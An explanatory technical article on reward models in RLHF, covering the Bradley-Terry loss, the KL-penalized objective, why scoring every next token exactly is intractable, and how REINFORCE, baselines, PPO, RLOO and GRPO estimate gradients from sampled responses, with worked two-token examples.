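# Limits of reward models in RLHF, and why training samples responses instead of scoring every next token

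## What does a reward model do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The method suits qualities such as helpfulness, which nobody has a formula for but most people can recognize when they compare two replies.

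*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and its version of the method is still the textbook one. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

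### Tokens, policies and rollouts

A language model writes text in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. As a rule of thumb, a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens from which the model chooses at each step. GPT-2's had 50,257 entries, and vocabularies have grown since. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 128,815 entries for DeepSeek-V3, 151,669 for Qwen3 and 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

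*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses the prompt "Do you know who the South African president is?" as its running example. The prompt comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Suppose a model has so far written "As of my last update, Cyril". The prompt and those words form a prefix, from which the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Whatever token begins "Ramaphosa" gets nearly all of the probability, and every other token, even an absurd one, gets a tiny probability. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end of the response.

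In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability is a policy, so the language model in training is the policy and its actions are tokens. A complete response drawn from it during training is a rollout. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prefix before it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

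A policy assigns a probability to every reply it could write to the question about the president, so two rollouts from the same prompt will usually differ.

### The training pipeline

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers written by people. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage. The resulting model follows instructions passably and is usually the starting point for the later stages.

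The next step is to collect preferences. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt, and a labeler says which is better. In the PRISM example, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The labeler preferred GPT-4's answer. The dataset records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the labeler's reason. Ziegler and colleagues had tried asking for absolute ratings, but people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks. Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each labeler by asking for a ranking of four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

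The reward model then trains on these pairs and replaces the labelers in the last stage, reinforcement learning. The policy generates rollouts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring ones more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. Their reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

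The reward model applies a limited number of human judgments to far more responses than labelers could read during training. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million rollouts in a training run, but used only 60,000 human comparisons for their summarization tasks and as few as 5,000 for their tasks on writing style. The reward model scored responses that, in nearly all cases, no person had ever seen.

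### How preferences become scores

Getting from "this one is better" to a number takes a statistical model of choice. The usual one, from 1952, bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, writes each strength as the exponential of a score $r$, which leaves a probability that depends only on the gap between two scores:

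$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.5 and the Zuma answer 1.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The predicted chance would be 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3.

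The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeler actually made:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

With a gap of 1 in the right direction, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler had picked Zuma, the gap would count as −1 and the loss would be 1.31. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the response the labeler rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already orders correctly with high confidence therefore hardly change it.

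This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 2.5 therefore does not mean that a response is good. It also does not mean that the response is better than one that scored 1.5 on another prompt, because no labeler compared responses across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

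The gap between two responses' scores is the log odds that one is preferred to the other, but the zero point is arbitrary, so developers set it for convenience. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled their scores to a variance of 1, so the gaps between them are no longer log odds.

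A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. At each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers called its hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Meta's LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues. A policy's output layer turns this list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a small one that computes a single number, a weighted sum of the entries. They read the number at the last token of the response because each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so only the last one depends on the whole text.

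In a single pass over a finished text, a policy produces a probability for every possible next token at every position, while a reward model produces one usable number. The two networks can also differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved computation and because training a reward model as large as the policy could be unstable.

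### What the policy maximizes

Reinforcement learning needs a stated goal, and in RLHF the goal has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the expected reward, averaged over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over the policy's responses to them. The second part is a penalty for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of an earlier model. That model is usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, though Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning can also serve. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

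The measure of drift is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler):

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

For a single response, the logarithm is 0 if both models assign it the same probability, and about 0.69 if the policy assigns it twice the probability that the reference does. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses. A response's probability is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which uses this sum to give each token its own share of the KL penalty and adds the reward model's score once, at the end of the response.

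Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer, and it keeps responses similar to the text the reward model was trained on. The second reason implies that the reward model's scores are reliable only for such text.

On paper the problem even has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for a method that does without a separate reward model:

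$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

To get the best policy, multiply the reference policy's probability for each response by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, then rescale with $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. With $\beta=0.5$, scoring one point higher than another response multiplies a response's relative odds by $e^2$, about 7.4. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't matter here that the scores have no fixed zero point.

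The catch is in the expectation. Written out for one prompt, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

and the sum runs over every response that the policy could possibly write: every wording of the Ramaphosa answer, every wording of the Zuma answer, and every string of nonsense with a nonzero probability. $Z(x)$ is a sum over the same set. There are far too many terms to compute, so training estimates the average from a handful of rollouts.

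### Other uses and other sources of reward

A reward model can improve answers without any change to the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the software draws $n$ responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. If the policy has only two possible answers, both equally likely, best-of-n returns the higher-scoring one with probability $1-1/2^n$, or 94% for $n=4$. Many papers had stated that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the policy it samples from is exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. One of their examples is the two-answer case above, where the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx 0.69$ but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

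*What should post-training optimize?* (2026) points out that RLHF raises the average score of a response, while best-of-n depends on the few highest-scoring responses among many. Training can therefore improve the typical response without improving the best of a hundred.

A learned reward is a network's estimate of human preference, while a verifiable reward comes from a check that a program can run, such as a unit test or a comparison with an answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with such a check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends doing this wherever a task allows it, though open-ended helpfulness mostly does not.

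### Three limits

Where a reward model is still necessary, three things limit its use in training: the computation it requires, the accuracy of its scores, and how little information one score gives about the parts of a response.

The objective takes a lot of compute to evaluate because each term in the sum requires a complete response and a pass of a large network over it. Each update also changes the policy, which makes the old average out of date.

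Even a perfectly computed average of a reward model's scores could be inaccurate, because the scores are predictions. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that tests how often reward models pick the better response, concludes that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF.

Even if every score were right, we would still not know which parts of a response mattered. GPT-4's answer about the president named the correct person, hedged about the date and suggested checking elsewhere, and we can't tell from the labeler's choice which of these made the difference. Reading a standard reward model's output partway through a response does not supply this detail either. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven such models and measured how often they ranked the better response of a pair higher. They were right 84% to 94% of the time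 at the last token, but 48% to 60% of the time at the midpoint. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

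## Why is it impractical to score every possible next token exactly?

Learning from a few rollouts seems inefficient because the final reward gives no direct information about the tokens that the policy could have drawn but didn't. An alternative is to work out how good every candidate token would be at each prefix and move probability toward the better ones.

"How good" here means the next-token value: the average final reward over all the ways the policy might finish the response once it has added that token. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, wrote this down for a model that captions images. With $s$ for a prefix, $v$ for a candidate token and $sv$ for the prefix with the token added, the next-token value $Q$ and the value of the prefix $V$ are

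$$Q(s,v)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\mid \text{the text begins with } sv\big],\qquad V(s)=\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid s)\,Q(s,v)$$

The gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises expected reward fastest, then has an exact form:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\nabla\pi(v\mid s_t)\,Q(s_t,v)\Big]$$

The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so a single response would give the policy a training signal for every token it could have written at every position. Liu and colleagues did not compute the whole sum, even though their captioning model had a vocabulary of only 8,855 words. They estimated $Q$ for the word the model had sampled, by completing the caption several times and averaging the rewards.

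Scoring every possible next token exactly is impractical because there are too many possible responses, a reward model produces only one score per pass, and its score for an unfinished response has no defined meaning.

### An example small enough to work out

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response is exactly two tokens long. The policy starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, it writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After B, it writes A or B with probability 0.5 each.

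| Response | Probability | Reward | Probability × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| BA | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| BB | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to an expected reward of 2.5. The next-token value of A at the start is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and that of B is 4. Weighting those two values by 0.5 each and adding them gives the same expected reward, 2.5.

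So B is the better first token by three points, even though the best response starts with A, because this policy fails to complete that response nine times in ten after writing A. A next-token value depends on the policy that will continue from that token, so it changes when the policy does. If training raised the probability of B after A from 0.1 to 0.4, the two first tokens would be worth the same, and above 0.4 A would be the better choice. A complete table of exact values would therefore start going out of date with the first update.

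RLHF's objective contains the average score of a prefix's completions, not the best score. A policy that starts with A today earns 1, and crediting it with 10 would reward it for a B that it seldom writes. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues for using the best completion's score in guided generation, where a reward model helps a frozen language model choose tokens as it writes. In a similar example from the paper, the best response scores 6 but shares its prefix with an equally likely one that scores −6. That prefix averages 0 and loses to one that always leads to a 4, which the paper regards as a defect. The argument has some force in guided generation because the reward model will also help choose the later tokens.

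### Too many responses

The toy problem has four responses. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a length of 1,000 positions, with shorter responses padded to full length, gives

$$128{,}000^{1{,}000}=10^{\,1{,}000\,\times\,\log_{10}128{,}000}\approx 10^{5107}$$

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, count responses the same way and note that there are too many to compute exact gradients. Faster hardware would barely help, because a computer 128,000 times as fast could only cover responses one token longer.

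Most of those responses are gibberish with almost no probability, but leaving them out would still leave too many to score. Even two plausible tokens per position would give $2^{1000}$ responses, or about $10^{301}$. Pruning can also discard much of the total probability. If we keep enough tokens at each position to cover 99.9% of the probability there, the remaining 1,000-token responses cover only $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, of the total.

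A sum with an enormous number of terms can be easy to compute if it has the right structure. For example, we know that the probabilities of all $10^{5107}$ responses add up to 1 without adding them, because the next-token probabilities add up to 1 at every position. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, mention one class of simple language models, deterministic finite-state automata, for which efficient algorithms can compute a KL divergence over all strings exactly. Such a model has a limited number of internal states, so many different prefixes lead to the same state and an algorithm can treat them as one. Prefixes can't be merged this way when scoring a modern language model's responses, because the model has a different hidden state for practically every prefix and a reward model's score can depend on any combination of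 words in the response.

The formula for the best possible policy might seem to offer a way around this, since it gives the answer without any training. But it divides by the normalizing sum

$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

which has one term for every response. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call it intractable for that reason, and they point out that each prompt has its own.

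$Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two finished responses. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization (DPO) on this cancellation. They substitute the formula into the Bradley-Terry model, which leaves a loss containing only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the preferred and rejected responses. They then train the policy on this loss.

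Writing a response is another matter, because it takes next-token probabilities. Define $W(s)$ as the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all the ways the reference policy might complete the prefix $s$. The best policy's next-token probabilities are then

$$\pi^*(v\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid s)\,\frac{W(sv)}{W(s)}$$

$Z(x)$ no longer appears, but each $W$ is a sum over continuations. At the first position, $W(sv)$ has about $10^{5102}$ terms for each candidate token. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same ratio of sums and also concludes that the work grows exponentially with the length of the response. Zhao and colleagues train additional functions to approximate $W$ and use weighted samples to correct for the approximation.

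We can calculate the best policy exactly in the two-token example. If the policy in the table is the reference policy and $\beta=2$, then $W(A)=0.9\times e^{0}+0.1\times e^{5}\approx 15.7$ and $W(B)=e^{2}\approx 7.4$, so the best policy starts with A 68% of the time. It starts with A this often because it then writes B with probability 0.94 instead of 0.1. With a heavier penalty for drifting from the reference policy, $\beta=5$, it starts with A only 42% of the time. We can't get either percentage from the current next-token values of 1 and 4, because how often the best policy writes each first token depends on what it would do with the second.

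### One score per pass

Suppose we sample one response of 1,000 tokens, rather than summing over all responses, and compute an exact sum over the 128,000-token vocabulary at each of its prefixes. That gives 128,000 × 1,000, or 1.28 × 10⁸, candidates, which is a manageable number.

A policy assigns a probability to every possible next token in one pass over the response, and each additional candidate adds only one row to the matrix of its output layer. A reward model has a single output, so to compare 128,000 candidates, we would have to append each one to the prefix and run the reward model on every resulting text.

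Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, calculated how many tokens a reward model must process to score $k$ candidates at each of $m$ positions. If the model rereads the whole text for every candidate, the number is proportional to $km^2$. If its hidden states don't depend on later tokens, it can reuse stored computations for the prefix and process only the new token for each candidate, which makes the number proportional to $km$. The stored computations take up GPU memory, which slows generation.

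For the 1,000-token response, rereading the preceding text for every candidate would mean processing about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ tokens. Caching reduces this to 1.28 × 10⁸, one for each candidate. Scoring only the finished response requires processing 1,000 tokens.

To turn that into time, we can use a rule of thumb that Rashid and colleagues (2024) apply: processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter of the network. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scoring every candidate along one response takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need half an hour. Scoring one response to each of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage would take that chip about 21 months, or a hundred such chips under a week. This is a very inefficient use of computation compared with ordinary rollouts, but it isn't impossible,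 and faster chips, smaller reward models and shorter lists of candidates would all reduce the time.

People who do guided generation already save computation in these ways. Deng and Raffel score only the most probable tokens. With GPT-2 Small as the reward model, their method makes generation take 3.4 times as much computation for GPT-2 Large, but adds only about 3% for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Rashid and colleagues (2024) score ten candidates per position with a reward model about a twentieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which adds 47% to the computation needed for generation. At the same amount of computation per candidate, scoring 128,000 of them would add about 6,000 times the computation needed for generation. Another option is a reward model with one output per vocabulary entry, which cut the average generation time from 19.4 seconds to 2.99 in Rashid and colleagues'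 2025 paper.

All of this buys scores for unfinished text, though. A standard reward model has learned to score complete responses, and to give it one we have to let the policy finish each candidate. A candidate early in the response has nearly 1,000 tokens still to come and a late one has hardly any, so the average is about 500. Completing every candidate once takes

$$128{,}000\times\sum_{t=1}^{1000}(1000-t)\approx 6.4\times 10^{10}$$

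generated tokens. Under the same assumptions, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the chip would now need ten days for a single response. This is optimistic, because a policy must generate tokens one after another, while a reward model can read a finished text in parallel. The 128 million completions are also 64 times as many as the two million rollouts in one of Ziegler and colleagues' entire training runs.

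Even then, we would not have the next-token values. Each value is an average of the reward over possible completions, and one completion gives only one sample. In the two-token example, completing A once gives a reward of 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, so it never gives the true value of 1.

### What does a score for half a response mean?

A reward model's training does not determine what score it should give a prefix, although the network will return a number for any text. We therefore can't skip the completions and rely on its output at each prefix, even though that would save a great deal of work.

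The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the scores of complete responses. Rashid and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model which minimizes this loss may give prefixes arbitrary scores. Their argument treats the score of a text as the sum of rewards for its tokens. Preference data can determine the total for a complete response, but many different sequences of token rewards add up to the same total, so a prefix's score can take any value.

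Their example is a reward model that gives every prefix a 0 and every complete response its proper score, which makes its loss as low as possible. In guided generation, however, all candidates would tie at every position before the last, so the language model would write as it would without guidance. Similarly, a reward model for the two-token problem could score the four responses perfectly while scoring prefix A at 100 and prefix B at −100. Swapping those two prefix scores would leave the loss unchanged.

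Adding an end-of-response token to the prefix would make the reward model score it as a complete response, but we want the average reward over what the policy would write next. For example, "As of my last update, Cyril" is a good start to an answer about South Africa's president but a bad complete answer.

The theorem covers what the loss permits, which is not necessarily what a trained network does. A reward model starts as a language model and uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about the ends of responses could well carry over to the middle. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed.

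Rashid and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model on 40 pairs of summaries. They cut off a quarter of the pairs at 25% of their length, a quarter at 50% and a quarter at 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 43% to 50% of the partial ones. Each length had only about ten pairs, and fewer after ties were removed, so this result is suggestive at best.

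Nikulkov's much larger test supports the same conclusion, with accuracy close to guessing at the midpoint of a response. The scores were also erratic. In a standard reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared change in output from one token to the next was 9.2, which corresponds to a jump of about three points. A three-point gap between two finished responses would mean a 95% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one. The jumps were smaller in the largest model, at about one point, but most tokens change a response's likely quality by far less than that.

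Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, cut pairs of dialogue responses short and checked how often reward models still ranked the eventual winner higher. The models did so 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. Some of this error is unavoidable, since the first five tokens of two answers rarely settle which is better, and even exact next-token values would often get it wrong. But when GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, standing in for human judges, compared the prefixes themselves, the reward models agreed with them more than 65% of the time, while the judges' verdicts on five-token prefixes matched the final preference less than 45% of the time. The reward models' scores therefore seem to reflect how good the text looks so far rather than how well it is likely to turn out.

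However, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, found that ordinary reward models remain fairly accurate on unfinished responses that end with a complete unit of meaning. They locate these points by tracking the language model's uncertainty, which tends to jump at the first token of a new unit. Scores at these points correlated strongly with the scores of the full responses, and Li and colleagues compare these partial scores to a value function. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a correlation between partial and final scores that rises from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third.

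I would not put much weight on that 0.97.

The correlation comes from 50 prompts and one reward model, and a longer prefix shares more of its text with the finished response. Part of the correlation may also reflect differences between prompts, which don't help choose between two tokens after the same prompt. The result from Li and colleagues is harder to dismiss, but it applies to the ends of phrases, while exact next-token scoring needs a score after every candidate token, including those that stop in the middle of a phrase or a word.

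Faster hardware doesn't make these scores meaningful. It can allow more completions per candidate, which improves the estimates of the next-token values. The alternative to running more completions is to train a model on a different target.

### Why the KL penalty is easier

The other half of the RLHF objective, the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, also involves a sum over every response, and Amini and colleagues note that nobody can compute it exactly for neural language models. At a single prefix, though, the exact calculation is easy:

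$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s)=\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(v\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid s)}$$

One pass of each model over a 1,000-token response gives every probability in this sum at every position. Each pass produces 1.28 × 10⁸ probabilities, the same as the number of candidates to score, and training has to run both passes anyway.

The usual estimate of the KL divergence uses only the token that the policy drew, taking the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for it and the reference policy's. Suppose that after A the policy has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, as before, and the reference policy has 0.5 and 0.5. The exact divergence at that prefix is 0.37. The one-token estimate is 0.59 nine times in ten and −1.61 otherwise. It is right on average, but a single draw can be far off and even negative, which a KL divergence can never be.

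Amini and colleagues sample responses but use the exact sum at each prefix. The total is still an estimate because the prefixes come from sampled responses, but they prove that it is right on average and never has a higher variance than the usual estimate. The order of the running time stays the same. When they trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, applying a version of this method to the gradient made training more stable, and the resulting models more often achieved the best available reward for a given amount of drift.

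We could also compute the expected reward exactly if we knew $Q(s,v)$ for every token, since $\sum_v \pi(v\mid s)\,Q(s,v)$ is just as short a sum. The policy provides the probabilities, but no network in the standard pipeline provides the 128,000 values of $Q(s,v)$.

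## How do sampled responses replace the exact sum, and how noisy are they?

Training doesn't need those 128,000 values because the gradient of the expected reward is also an average over the policy's own responses, and sampled responses can estimate that average. An estimate from a single sample can be far off, though, and the common training algorithms differ mainly in how they reduce that error.

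### Turning the sum into an average

For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum of $\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$ over all responses. Changing the policy's parameters changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\sum_{y} r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi(y\mid x)$$

This is not yet an average, because nothing in it weights each response by its probability. The log-derivative identity fixes that. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and substituting gives

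$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy draws each response with the probability that weights it in this sum, so we can draw one response, score it, and use $r\,\nabla\log\pi$ as an estimate of the gradient. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the exact gradient on average. This is the REINFORCE algorithm from 1992.

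A response's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so the estimate is too:

$$r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Lambert's textbook shows how to do this in three lines of code that add up the log probabilities of the tokens, multiply the sum by the reward, and compute the gradient with automatic differentiation. The reward model runs once per sampled response.

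The tokens that the policy didn't draw need no scores because other rollouts draw them. A response with probability one in a thousand appears, on average, in only one rollout in a thousand, but the division by $\pi$ in $\nabla\pi/\pi$ makes its contribution a thousand times as large when it does. The estimate is noisier than the exact formula in the previous section, both because it uses the one token drawn instead of the sum over the vocabulary and because it uses the reward of a single completion instead of that token's value $Q$.

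In the two-token example, the first-token logit of A is the number that the output layer assigns to A before converting such numbers into probabilities. With A and B equally likely, raising this logit changes $\log\pi(A)$ at a rate of 0.5 and $\log\pi(B)$ at a rate of −0.5. The exact gradient is A's probability times the difference between A's next-token value and the average reward, or 0.5 × (1 − 2.5) = −0.75. It is negative because B is currently the better first token.

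| Response | Probability | Reward | Estimate from the raw reward | Estimate after subtracting 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.05 | 10 | +5 | +3.75 |
| AA | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| BA or BB | 0.50 | 4 | −2 | −0.75 |
| Average | | 2.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Standard deviation | | | 1.64 | 1.06 |

Both columns of estimates average −0.75, but a rollout of AB raises A's logit, which is the wrong direction, and raises it by more than any other rollout lowers it.

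### Why subtracting a baseline is free

The last column of the table subtracts the average reward from each score before multiplying. A number subtracted in this way is a baseline, and what remains of the reward is the advantage. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged because probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_{y}\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

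In the example, the baseline contributes $b$ × 0.5 half of the time and $b$ × −0.5 the other half, so its average contribution is zero. But it does affect the noise. A baseline of 2.5 lowers the variance from 2.69 to 1.13, the same reduction as using 2.4 times as many rollouts.

A learned reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, so a baseline is more or less necessary. Adding 100 to all four rewards changes the raw estimates to +55, +50 and −52. They still average −0.75, but their standard deviation is now 51. Subtracting a baseline of 102.5 reproduces the values in the last column of the table exactly.

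The proof requires that $b$ not depend on the sampled response. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) state this condition for each token, allowing a baseline to use anything that is independent of the current token given the text before it. A reference answer and other rollouts with their rewards meet this condition, but later tokens of the same response and that response's reward generally don't.

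When training a real language model, the benefit of a better baseline depends on what it replaces. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to raise the best score among several responses instead of the average score. The existing method was unbiased, but its advantages were never negative. Adding a suitable baseline cut the gradient variance by an average of 77.4% during training, about the same reduction as using 4.4 times as many independent rollouts.

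### Three ways to set the baseline

The natural baseline is the value of the prefix. Computing it exactly would take too long, so algorithms estimate it.

PPO trains a second network, called a critic or value function, which is usually a copy of the language model with a single output. It learns to predict the final reward from each prefix in a rollout, so it produces one number per visited prefix rather than one per candidate next token. In the two-token example, a perfect critic would predict 2.5 at the start, 1 after A and 4 after B.

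REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does without a critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the mean reward of the other responses as the baseline for each one:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

The other responses are independent draws, so this baseline adds no bias. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument for a setting where no checker can grade the answer and the reward is the log probability that the policy assigns to a reference answer.

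Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, uses the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a group of eight responses contains one AB, three AAs and four that start with B. The rewards have a mean of 3.25 and a standard deviation of 3.15.

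| Response | Reward | Perfect critic: first token, second token | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 10 | 7.5, 9 | 7.71 | 2.14 |
| AA | 0 | −2.5, −1 | −3.71 | −1.03 |
| BA or BB | 4 | 1.5, 0 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

RLOO and GRPO give every token of a response the same advantage, so both tokens of BA get credit even though the second made no difference. The critic gives the second token an advantage of 0 because the value after B was already 4.

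GRPO's group mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the independence condition, so Takashiro and colleagues class the plain group mean as biased. The harm is small, though. Venkatraman and colleagues show that before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, its advantage is exactly $(K-1)/K$ times RLOO's. With eight rollouts, every update is then 12.5% smaller than RLOO's and points in the same direction. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, is therefore equivalent to RLOO up to this factor.

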